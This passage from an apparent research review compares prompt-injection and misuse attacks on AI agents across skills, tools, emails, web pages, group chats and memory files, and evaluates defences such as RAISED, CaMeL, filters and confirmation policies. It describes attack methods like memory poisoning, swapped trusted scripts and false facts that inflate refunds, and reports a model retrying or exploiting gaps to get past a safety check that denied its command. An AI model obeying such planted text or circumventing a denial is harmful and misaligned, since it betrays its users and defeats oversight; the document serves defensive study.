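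The skill figures are imprecise. The published rates are all multiples of one-eighteenth, which suggests that only about 18 tasks used a skill alone. A single task would then move the rate by more than five points. The goals also differed between surfaces. For GPT-5.4, attacks that combined a skill and a tool succeeded 43.6% of the time, about half the rate for skills alone. Giving the attacker a second place to write shouldn't weaken the attack, so the tasks in the combined group were probably harder.

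Other combinations succeeded more often than their parts. Against GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's SDK, attacks through tools alone succeeded 50.1% of the time, compared with 65.6% for attacks through a tool and the environment together. Chen and colleagues describe an attack made of requests that each look harmless. One message adds "update the emergency contact" to the user's to-do list, another adds a deposit payment to that contact, and a calendar note contains an instruction to work through the list. An agent that completes every item sends money to the attacker. A filter that examines one message at a time would be unlikely to stop any of them.

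Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSafety*, compared surfaces more evenly, with 40 cases each for skills, emails and web pages, spread over the same five lines of work. They tested five models in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers. Each run was a conversation of 64 turns, and the agent did ordinary work for about 45 of them before it met the hostile text. Attacks succeeded at these rates:

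| Model | Skill (%) | Email (%) | Web page (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5 | 55.0 | 37.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 77.5 | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 82.5 | 67.5 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.0 | 75.0 | 60.0 |
| Average | 75.5 | 60.5 | 43.0 |

For every model, the rate was highest for skills, lower for emails and lowest for web pages. Wei and colleagues report slightly different averages (69.4%, 60.5% and 38.4%) because they also include tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two other harnesses, which counts that model three times.

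In those extra tests, the order wasn't the same in every harness. In the Nanobot harness, attacks through emails succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often than attacks through skills (62.5% vs. 50.0%), and in NemoClaw the two tied at 58.3%. The reversal in Nanobot amounts to five cases at most, so it could be chance. Web pages came last in all three harnesses.

One case helps explain why attacks through skills are so effective. When Wei and colleagues replaced a script that was already in the workspace with a hostile one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran it without inspecting it again. When they added similar hostile code as a new file, the agent read it, worked out what it did and refused to run it. If this holds more generally, an attacker would do better to corrupt an update to a skill that people already use than to publish a new one.

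The kinds of attack that succeeded differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked data in 65% of the data-theft cases but never forwarded credentials or took a destructive action. GPT-5.1 did each of these in at least 60% of the relevant cases. Two agents with the same overall attack success rate could therefore expose their owners to very different losses.

### Strangers, colleagues and files

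Email attacks succeeded far less often in LivePI than in ClawSafety. Zhao and colleagues also tested OpenClaw, on a real server with working test accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet that held a small balance. The attacker's goals included disabling the firewall, sending out a summary of private emails and transferring cryptocurrency. A language model judged each run, and where an attack should have left evidence, such as a sent email or a transaction, the researchers checked for that too. They found these success rates:

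| Surface (number of cases) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Code repository (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| File on the computer (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Public web page (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

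Both studies tested Kimi K2.5 in the same harness. Hostile emails succeeded against it 60% of the time in ClawSafety and 6% of the time in LivePI. Differences in the emails probably explain much of this gap. Wei and colleagues wrote the ClawSafety emails to look like routine requests from coworkers the agent already knew from the workspace, and revised them until they read naturally. Many of the LivePI emails asked for things that would be strange in any email, such as turning off the firewall.

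Wei and colleagues measured how much a familiar name helps an attacker. In each of eight cases, an email tried to get Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reveal five dummy secrets. The agent revealed all 40 when the sender's name matched a colleague in the workspace, and 19 when the researchers replaced every name with a job title. The sender's role also mattered in one finance case, where a request that appeared to come from the treasurer succeeded and one from the chief financial officer failed, perhaps because a treasurer is more likely to ask for that kind of data. Anyone can send an email, but an outsider needs to know something about the company to write one like this.

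ClawSafety's long conversations also raised its attack success rates. In a sample of finance cases, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 50.0% of the time in 10-turn conversations and 77.5% of the time in 64-turn conversations. A test in which the agent reads a hostile email in a fresh session may therefore underestimate the risk to an assistant in a long session.

The perfect score for group chats in LivePI has a simpler cause. Zhao and colleagues found that OpenClaw gave every group member's message the role label "user", while it labelled emails and web pages as tool results. The model therefore received a stranger's request as though the owner had typed it. The attack worked even when the stranger's account had no permission to message the agent privately. This is an indirect attack by the author test, but the flaw is in OpenClaw's access control, and a better model wouldn't necessarily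 fix it.

That flaw accounts for most of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. Fifteen came through group chats, two through code repositories and one through email. The overall success rate was 10.7%, but without the group chats it would be 3 out of 154, or 1.9%.

In LivePI, the fairest comparison is between files, emails and the web page, because Zhao and colleagues tested the same five goals and the same ten ways of presenting them on each. Averaged over the five models, attacks succeeded 25.2% of the time through the file, 9.2% through email and 4.0% through the web page. The file was a hand-over to-do list that the user had asked the agent to inspect. To-do lists already contain instructions, so an extra item would look less suspicious there than in a web tutorial.

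Coding agents encounter planted text in many more places. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) planted it in file names, file contents, configuration files, archives and command output, and gave 19 models 40 realistic tasks. Attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, but the rate was 4.6% on an image-processing task and 51.6% on a technical-writing task. GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as steps the task required. It obeyed them in 26.3% of attacked runs and finished the user's own task in 94.3%, so the user would often have had no reason to suspect an attack.

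These rates come from a simple harness that lets the model run one shell command at a time. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in that harness and reran them in Claude Code and Codex, where only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Some of that drop would probably occur in any repeat, because models don't always respond the same way twice, but the drop is too large to treat the INFUSE rates as estimates for commercial coding agents.

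### Memory

Gadgil and colleagues compare memory poisoning to cross-site scripting, an old attack in which someone gets their own code to run in a visitor's browser as if it belonged to the website. In a reflected attack, the attacker puts the code in a link. When someone clicks the link, the website copies the code into the page it sends back, and the code runs once, for that person. In a stored attack, the attacker saves the code on the website, for instance in a comment, and it runs for everyone who later opens the page containing it.

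An ordinary planted web page resembles the reflected attack because it affects the agent during the task in which it reads the page. A hostile note in a memory file resembles the stored attack, since it returns in every session that loads the file, even if the page it came from no longer exists.

Gadgil and colleagues built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and wrote hostile instructions directly into its memory files. One instruction, given with a harmless-sounding reason, was to include code in every new Python file that would print the user's private access key. They tested Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The planted instructions could change what the agents did in that session and in later ones, although success varied widely with the model and the goal. But showing the agents untrusted text rarely got them to rewrite their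 own memory files.

Memory is therefore hard for a stranger to reach, but a single success can do harm many times. In a hypothetical example, an agent saves a hostile note in 1% of attempts, loads it in 200 later sessions and obeys it in 20% of those. Each attempt causes an average of 0.01 × 200 × 0.2 = 0.4 harmful sessions. A web page that the agent reads once and obeys 20% of the time causes 0.2. If nobody finds the note first, the memory attack causes twice as many harmful sessions per attempt, even though 99% of attempts fail. A benchmark that stops at the end of the first session would miss nearly all of this harm.

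Attackers can also alter an agent's memory through software packages and skills. Gadgil and colleagues cite a demonstration by Cisco in which a malicious software package altered Claude Code's memory. Anthropic has since fixed the vulnerability. They also cite a report by the security company Snyk that malicious skills in ClawHub, a public registry, wrote to agents' memory files. Deleting such a skill may leave its instructions in the agent's memory.

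### False facts instead of orders

Most of these attacks tell the agent to do something, which may make them easier to detect. Wei and colleagues found a hint of this when they showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 three web dashboards with similar alarming notices. Two notices told the agent to update a record. The agent checked one against other sources and left the record alone, and it called the other a prompt injection. The third notice only stated that a security identifier didn't match the live system. The agent accepted this and reported the false problem to a vice-president as a reason to halt work. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but a larger study also suggests this pattern.

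Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, call this kind of attack task tampering. The agent continues the user's task, but the planted text changes the result. In one of their cases, a marketplace asks its agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund from the order record, which allows $899.99. The buyer uses the evidence they submit to raise the refund to $1,074.99. The agent would have issued a refund anyway, so only the amount looks unusual.

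The researchers wrote 90 such cases for three settings: an office assistant, a software project and a marketplace. In each case they kept the harmful result the same and varied what the planted text misrepresented. They tested five models without a defence, then added a filter that uses a language model to remove suspicious text from tool results:

| What the text targets | Example | No defence (%) | With the filter (%) |
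|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | The text asks for $1,074.99 | 15.0 | 2.4 |
| The rules | Policy adds repair costs to refunds | 21.2 | 5.4 |
| The consequences | A smaller refund will cause a payment dispute | 13.7 | 2.7 |
| The available actions | The system can't process a smaller refund | 19.0 | 3.9 |
| The meaning of a figure | The $899.99 leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4 | 9.5 |
| The current facts | The authorised refund is $1,074.99 | 18.6 | 12.1 |

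Without a defence, false facts succeeded only slightly more often than open demands. The filter created most of the difference. On the two models the researchers examined closely, it completely removed at least 78% of the demands but at most about 34% of the false facts and misread figures. A statement about an order looks like the ordinary evidence the agent needs, so the filter has little basis for removing it. A second defence, which restricts the tools and inputs an agent may use, reduced the average success rate only from 17.0% to 15.4%, because the attacks used tools the task required.

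These attacks stretch the usual definition of prompt injection, since the text needn't contain an instruction. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues propose that planted text is an injection when it is meant to influence a decision that its writer has no authority to make. A buyer may describe the damage, so a lie about it is ordinary misinformation, but inventing a refund policy counts as an attack because the buyer has no say over the marketplace's policy. The difference between direct and indirect attacks is also small here, since a buyer who made the same claim in a chat with the marketplace's support agent would be a direct attacker.

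In the benchmark, the user's request always told the agent which record to rely on. Real users often don't, so agents may be easier to mislead in practice. But the researchers also made sure that each task reached the decision the attacker wanted to influence, which raised the benchmark's rates because a real attacker can't guarantee this.

### Ease of access against success

Attacks tend to succeed most often on the surfaces that are hardest for an attacker to write to. Anyone can publish a web page, and web pages had the lowest success rates in both ClawSafety and LivePI. An attack through a tool description requires a malicious supplier or a break-in to a supplier's systems, and an attack through a skill requires a user to install the skill. The clearest exception is the group chats in LivePI, where any member could write and every attack worked.

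A high success rate can make up for a small audience. In the earlier invented example, a hostile page read by 10,000 agents compromised 50 of them. At the 75.5% average success rate that Wei and colleagues measured for skills, a malicious skill would need about 66 installations to do the same. A skill in a popular registry could easily reach that number, but it would be much harder inside a company that approves every skill before its staff can use it. A malicious supplier with thousands of customers could do far more damage, but there are few suppliers that large, and most would risk losing their business if they attacked their customers.

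Which indirect success rate to compare with the direct rate therefore depends on what the agent can read. For a support agent that reads customers' emails and has a fixed set of tools from the operator, the relevant results are those for email, which range from 2% to 75% depending on the model and on how well the attacker can imitate a trusted sender. For a personal assistant whose owner installs skills from strangers, the skill results matter more, and they are higher than most of the direct success rates in DTap.

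## How far defences close each route

Most of the success rates above come from agents with few protections. Companies usually add defences before they deploy an agent, and many of these help against only one of the two routes. One reason is that an agent can use retrieved text, such as a web page it is summarising, without following any instructions in it, but it can't do anything without following its user's instructions.

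This makes it easier to define a perfect defence against indirect attacks. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, compare how an agent behaves with and without the planted text. If *c* is the agent's context without that text, *c*′ is the same context with it, and *B* is the agent's behaviour for the rest of the task, the ideal is:

*B* of the defended agent in *c*′ = *B* of the original agent in *c*

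Direct attacks have no such standard, because removing the attacker's message would remove the whole task. The agent or its operator has to judge the request itself, and the right answer can depend on who is asking. For example, a request to find a way into a company's network is legitimate if it comes from a tester the company has hired, but misuse if it comes from a thief.

Operators can partly make up for this by checking customers' identities, limiting the number of messages per hour and closing accounts after repeated attacks. These controls don't reach the author of a planted web page, who may have no account.

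### Training models to resist attacks

Training a model to rank instructions by source can help against both direct and indirect attacks, since the user ranks below the operator and tool outputs rank below the user. This ranking doesn't determine which user requests are harmful, so developers also train models to refuse some requests.

OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. According to *GPT-Red* (2026), the company built the attacker because human testing didn't scale and its newest models already scored too close to perfect on the common robustness tests for those tests to reveal much.

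Training a model to distrust tool outputs can also make it less useful. In one example from Dhouib and colleagues, a user asks an agent to change a password without further help. The original model finds the verification code through its tools and changes the password. A model trained to resist planted instructions asks the user for the code instead. Dhouib and colleagues suggest that the model saw many tool outputs in training with instructions to ignore, but few with legitimate guidance to follow.

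Their own method, RAISED, starts with a frozen copy of the model. This copy invents small simulated tasks, many of which require following guidance from a tool, and then solves them. For the tasks it solves, it also writes hostile text to insert into the tools' outputs, without seeing the user's request. A second, trainable copy then works through the same solutions, sometimes with the hostile text present and sometimes without. At every step it learns to give the next token the same probabilities that the frozen copy gave when no hostile text was there. The training minimises

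loss = average over tasks of Σᵢ *D*(*q*ᵢ ‖ *p*ᵢ)

where *q*ᵢ is the frozen copy's set of probabilities for token *i*, *p*ᵢ is the trainable copy's, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when they are identical. On tasks without hostile text, the same loss keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

Dhouib and colleagues compared RAISED with four other defences on Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, using two benchmarks of agents with planted text in their tools' outputs. AgentDyn differs from AgentDojo in that some of its tasks require the agent to follow legitimate instructions in third-party content. SecAlign++ is an earlier training method that teaches a model to prefer answers to the user's request over answers to planted instructions. These are the results, in percent:

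| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeed | AgentDojo: tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | AgentDyn: attacks that succeed | AgentDyn: tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 84.5 | 64.0 | 53.4 | 61.7 |
| Repeating the user's request | 34.1 | 83.5 | 64.4 | 56.1 | 60.0 |
| Marking untrusted text | 43.9 | 80.4 | 55.8 | 54.6 | 61.7 |
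| Filter (PromptGuard 2) | 16.1 | 84.5 | 42.9 | 37.9 | 60.0 |
| SecAlign++ | 1.1 | 77.3 | 74.8 | 1.0 | 45.6 |
| RAISED | 1.0 | 83.5 | 80.5 | 1.6 | 60.0 |

Both training methods stopped nearly all of the attacks. SecAlign++ lowered ordinary performance by 7 points on AgentDojo and 16 on AgentDyn, while RAISED lowered it by less than 2 points on either. The pattern was less clear on a second model, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, where RAISED cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 11.7% to 0.5% and SecAlign++ cut it to 4.0%. Neither method reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks that this model completed.

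RAISED shouldn't help against a hostile user, because the user's message is the same in both versions of the training task and the trainable copy learns to respond to it as the frozen copy did. If the original model would have given a customer an improper refund, the defended one probably will too. The experiments covered only attacks in tool outputs, not hostile tool descriptions or skills, which reach the model by another path.

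### Marking, filtering and confirmation

Operators can add some defences without retraining the model. They can put markers around untrusted text, or repeat the user's request after it so that the request is the last thing the model reads. Neither helped much on Gemma, and attacks succeeded slightly more often with marking on both benchmarks. Repeating the request also lowered Gemma's score from 57.0 to 33.0 on BFCL, a benchmark of ordinary tool use with no attacks. Both methods are aimed at indirect attacks, and repeating the request doesn't help against a dishonest user because the request is itself the attack.

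A filter is a separate classifier that looks for attacks before the main model reads the text. Dhouib and colleagues tested one that cut successful attacks on AgentDojo by more than half, but the agent then completed only 42.9% of its tasks under attack, down from 64.0% without the filter. This is probably because blocking a tool's output also removes information the agent needs. An attacker who can't steal anything could still plant text to stop the agent from working.

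Filters can defend against direct attacks too, by checking the user's messages or the agent's replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists classifiers among the production safeguards that make jailbreaks much harder. But a harmful request can look like legitimate work, especially in security or biology, so a strict filter will also block some honest users.

Asking the user to confirm risky actions mainly protects against indirect attacks, because in a direct attack the user is the attacker. Confirmation can still help against direct attacks if someone else gives it, such as a manager who approves large refunds.

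OpenAI measured the effect of a policy that specifies when the agent should pause for approval, for instance before some purchases and messages. In simulated workplaces, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had a much lower rate of harmful outcomes without the policy, and the policy reduced it only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Its rate of data leaks was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

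These tests used ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions to provoke mistakes, so they provide little evidence of how well confirmation works against deliberate attacks. A hijacked agent might ignore the confirmation policy, because the policy is an instruction in the agent's context. Software that blocks the action until someone approves it would be more reliable, but it still depends on that person to refuse dangerous actions, and most of the paid developers in the experiment described earlier failed to refuse a dangerous command.

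### Limits that software enforces

An operator can reduce the damage from both kinds of attack by limiting what the agent can do. If the software lets a support agent open only the records of the customer who is logged in, neither that customer nor text planted in a support ticket can make the agent reveal someone else's. A cap on refunds works the same way. These limits don't depend on the model recognising the attack.

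Limiting an agent's access also reduces the work it can do. A support agent loses little if it can't open other customers' records, but a coding agent often needs a command line and internet access. Limits are also less effective against misuse, because a user who wants to break into another company's network may need the same tools as a legitimate programmer.

Some systems have a second model check risky actions. In OpenAI's Codex, a feature called Auto-review checks certain commands that would run outside the agent's sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little damage. If the second model judges a command unsafe, it blocks the command and instructs the agent not to try anything similar. The check could catch direct or indirect attacks, since it looks at the action itself. But when OpenAI tested how models react to a denial, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to circumvent it in 5% of runs, mostly by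 retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In 0.3% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited gaps in a badly configured version of the check.

A more radical approach is to decide what the agent will do before it reads anything untrusted. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system called CaMeL that does this. CaMeL uses only the user's request to determine which steps the agent performs and in what order, and it enforces security policies outside the model.

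Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in the latest email from Dana, a supplier. A system built like CaMeL would handle this as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the email, and writes a short program: fetch Dana's latest email, extract the amount and the account number, and make the payment.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When it needs the amount and account number, it gives the email to a second model that has no tools and can only return those values.
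3. The software keeps a record of where each value came from.
4. Before making the payment, the software checks it against a policy. The policy might allow payments only to accounts the user has saved, and require the user's approval for any other account.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox, that instruction can't add a step, because the program already exists and the model that reads the email can't call tools. The protection holds even if the instruction completely fools that model.

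The email can still supply a false value. If Dana's invoice asks for $900 instead of $600, the program will extract $900, and the policy will catch it only if it checks amounts. The task-tampering experiments exploited this weakness when they changed the size of a refund without changing what the agent did.

A fixed plan also makes some tasks harder. The planning model can't follow a procedure on a company wiki that it hasn't read, and it may not foresee that a website will require a code sent by email. Letting retrieved text add steps to the plan would help with some of these tasks, but it would also let an attacker who controls that text add steps. CaMeL is therefore better suited to tasks whose steps the agent can work out from the request than to open-ended research or debugging.

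CaMeL trusts the user's request, so by itself it doesn't stop a malicious user from having the planner write a malicious program. Its policies could still help. For example, a rule that a customer's records may go only to that customer would apply no matter who requested the program. But a policy can't distinguish a thief from a hired tester when either asks for help with an intrusion.

### Refusals and checks on users

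A model's main internal protection against misuse is refusal. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. A few months later, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often. Safety instructions in the system prompt of Claude's chat service improved the model's handling of such requests.

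Knowing who the user is can reduce this conflict between safety and usefulness. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. In a related approach, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

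Identity checks can fail if an attacker steals a verified user's account or lies when applying for access. They also do little to stop indirect attacks, because a verified employee's agent can still read a web page that contains malicious instructions.

None of these account controls exists for a model that people run on their own computers, and a determined user can remove any filter that comes with it. Preventing misuse of open-weight models therefore depends almost entirely on what the developer trained the model to refuse and whether users can undo that training. Users can still defend these models against indirect attacks, and have good reason to.

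### What developers report for current models

OpenAI has published results for both routes using GPT-Red. In the direct test, a user tries to override instructions from the system or the developer. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives those for GPT-6 Sol. Converted from resistance to attack success where necessary, the figures are:

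| Model | Direct attacks that succeed (%) | Indirect attacks that succeed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05 | 3.77 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01 | 2.87 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Indirect attacks succeeded about 75 times as often as direct ones against GPT-5.6 Sol and about 20 times as often against GPT-6 Astra. DTap found that direct attacks usually succeeded more often against agents on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Different definitions probably explain much of this conflict. DTap counted misuse as a direct attack, while OpenAI's direct test covers only attempts to override higher-ranking instructions. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so a very low success rate may partly mean that a model has learned to resist this particular attacker.

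OpenAI tests jailbreaks separately from prompt injection. One test in its system card for Astra uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, half of them written by an attacker that played no part in Astra's training. In another, attackers adjust their approach over a conversation, and the model passes only if it avoids giving harmful help in every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on both. But OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers it uses in production, so the results don't show how often someone could misuse the deployed product. They also can't be compared with the rates for prompt injection, because they measure whether the model gave harmful help.

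Astra's resistance to indirect attacks improved less in an outside test than in OpenAI's own. Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions on coding agents, agents with other tools and agents operating a screen. With safeguards on, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is about a threefold improvement, whereas the success rate in OpenAI's indirect test fell 18-fold. The two tests count success differently, so the ratios needn't match, but one would expect such a gap if some of the gain were specific to GPT-Red.

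Anthropic's figures come from other tests. According to the consultancy Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. In the card itself, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 has the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark, but that its overall resistance to attacks on agents is broadly comparable to that of two earlier models. In July, Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison, called Claude Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet".

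Smaller models that run on a home computer seem much easier to attack. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (Meta's Muse Glimmer team, 2026) reports that planted text succeeded in 28.4% of cases against Meta's own model, 25.6% against Gemma4-31B and 40.3% against Qwen3.6-27B. These figures are ASR@5, which normally counts a case as a success if any of five attempts works. Meta had trained its model to resist planted text, and penalised it whenever it carried out an action an attacker had requested.

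There is less outside evidence for Google. PromptArmor, a security company, presents its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark in which attacks have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark uses long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor sells security services and benefits from finding weaknesses, but if its claim is correct, Gemini 4 Carbon had resisted every attack in known benchmarks until this harder one was written.

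Comparisons are most reliable between models in the same test, such as GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra or Opus 4.8 with Fable 5, and much less reliable between companies. The 15-attempt figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0% in the July results that Schneier reproduced, but 27.0% in Gray Swan's test for the Astra card. The attacks or the settings must have changed, so Claude Opus 5's 2.0% in the July results can't be compared with Astra's 8.5%. Fable 5's 0.41% also can't be compared with Astra's 0.21%, because the first covers coding and the second covers a mixture of settings.

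Comparing the two routes is harder still, because only OpenAI's figures cover both with the same automated attacker. They suggest that after training, planted text remains a larger problem for OpenAI's models than users who try to override the operator's rules, but they don't show how large the risk from misuse is.

### Adaptive attacks

A low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks can give false confidence. Nasr and colleagues showed in 2025 that attacks adapted to particular defences defeated many that had looked strong on fixed tests. RAISED's 1.0% attack success rate may not hold against adapted attacks, because the attacks used to measure it were written without reference to the defended model. Dhouib and colleagues describe RAISED as one layer of protection, not a substitute for access control and limits on tools.

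The results also depend heavily on the choice of test. Without any defence, Gemma followed the attacker's instructions in at most 1.0% of the attacks in InjecAgent, an older benchmark, but in 39.5% of those in AgentDojo. Testing on InjecAgent alone would have made the model seem nearly immune.

In another test, OpenAI placed instructions on a simulated message board where an agent would find them during a browsing task. The instructions encouraged actions such as disclosing private information or approving illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs, although it obeyed only 3.77% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the message-board test to provoke failures, much as a determined attacker would. GPT-6 Astra followed the instructions in no runs, but OpenAI built the test around behaviour seen in earlier models, and revising the test against Astra might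 reveal other weaknesses.

Jailbreaks follow the same pattern. SuperAlign, a company blog about AI security, cites independent tests of several models in which attackers' success rate rose from under 10% to more than 70% as they revised their messages during a conversation.

Defences outside the model should hold up better against adaptive attacks, provided that the software has no bugs and the policies are right. Rewording a planted email won't give the agent access to a tool that the software has withheld. An adaptive attacker would instead look for a harmful action that the policy permits, such as a payment to an approved account for the wrong amount.

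### Low rates and many attempts

A small chance of success per attempt can add up over many attempts, as the earlier example of a user with 200 tries showed. According to SuperAlign, a single injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in one setting succeeded about 18% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was nearly 80%. With safeguards on, that chance was still above 50%. In a coding setting, none of 200 attempts worked.

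About a fifth of cases withstood all 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 18% chance of success, 20 attempts would have been enough to succeed at least once 98% of the time. The difference is probably because some targets are much harder than others, as in the earlier tests of repeated attempts.

The meaning of a published rate also depends on what it counts. If Fable 5's 0.41% is the chance of success per attempt, and attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 tries would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios that attackers broke within 200 tries, the model is far safer.

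Limits on users make repeated direct attacks harder. In a hypothetical example, each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the operator closes an account after 10 suspicious messages. One account gives the attacker about a 5% chance of success, compared with 63% if it allowed 200 attempts. The attacker would need about 20 accounts per success on average. That is a serious obstacle if each account must belong to a verified organisation, but a minor one if opening an account takes only an email address.

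Nobody can limit planted text this way, because the attempts come from the victims' own agents. If agents on GPT-6 Astra read hostile text a million times, the 0.21% success rate in OpenAI's test would mean about 2,100 compromised tasks. At the 0.01% direct rate, dishonest users would need about 21 million attempts to get the same number of successes. Most text planted by real attackers is probably less effective than GPT-Red's, so 2,100 may be much too high, but it could be much too low if an attacker has already found a text that works against Astra.

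## Attack attempts observed on the web and in deployed systems

At a fixed success rate, the number of compromised agents depends on how often agents encounter hostile text in ordinary use. Security companies and researchers have published figures on this, but they count different things. Web scans count hostile text on pages that agents may never open, while filters in front of deployed agents count attempts to reach those agents, and neither method measures how many attacks worked.

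For planted web pages, the three quantities are related as follows:

successful attacks = hostile pages × readings by agents per page × chance that a reading succeeds

A hostile message from a user reaches the agent as soon as the attacker sends it, so each message is one attempt. A planted page produces an attempt only when an agent reads it, so a thousand pages could produce no attempts or millions.

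### How much planted text is on the web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The addresses made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Of the 27,860 matches, more than half were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection. The other 12,075 were injections, on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

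Those pages belonged to only 285 hosts (a host is roughly one website), and the sites' own operators had written 81% of the injections. The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. Of these injections, 95% came from 54 templates. One template, a request for the model to tell a story, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. The number of pages is therefore much higher than the number of people planting text.

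Many of these injections would never reach an agent. Just over half are in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display. If an agent's software passes on only the text of the page, the model never receives the headers. Injections were also less common on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones, and agents probably visit popular sites more often.

Planted text can stay on a web page for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues looked for archived copies of the affected pages from a year earlier, and 66% of the copies they found already contained an injection.

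### What the planted text asks for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the 15,387 injections by purpose. The categories overlap because one text can have several purposes:

| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or degrade its output | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 |
| Override instructions, with no clear further purpose | 2,632 |
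| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Most of the disruptive texts are requests for nonsense, such as random numbers. Only 157 contain harmful commands, such as one to delete a database. Thirteen injections, fewer than one in a thousand, are aimed at theft. Nine of these are requests for the system prompt and four are requests for other secrets.

Many of the others are attempts by website owners to control how AI systems use their pages. For example, an owner might add text to an application form telling any AI that fills it in to include a particular word, so that the owner can spot automated applications. This fits a broad definition of prompt injection because the text is meant to override the user's request. However, it poses little danger to the user's data or money.

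Google found a similar mixture in *AI threats in the wild* (2026). It searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages, for well-known injection phrases. Gemini classified the matches and people checked the results. Most were pranks, advertising, guidance for AI summaries or attempts to keep agents away. The few that aimed to steal data or delete files mostly looked like experiments or pranks. Google found no significant number of the advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025.

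Google reported that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it published no counts. The increase could have been from, say, 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300, which would pose very different risks to anyone running an agent.

Security companies have found planted text that looks more like the work of criminals. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published by Palo Alto Networks in March 2026, describes a scam advertisement for "military" glasses. The page contained 24 attempts, most of them hidden, to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Unit 42 also found text meant to make an agent buy a subscription. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* reports attempts to commit fraud, destroy data and steal API keys, which are passwords that programs use.

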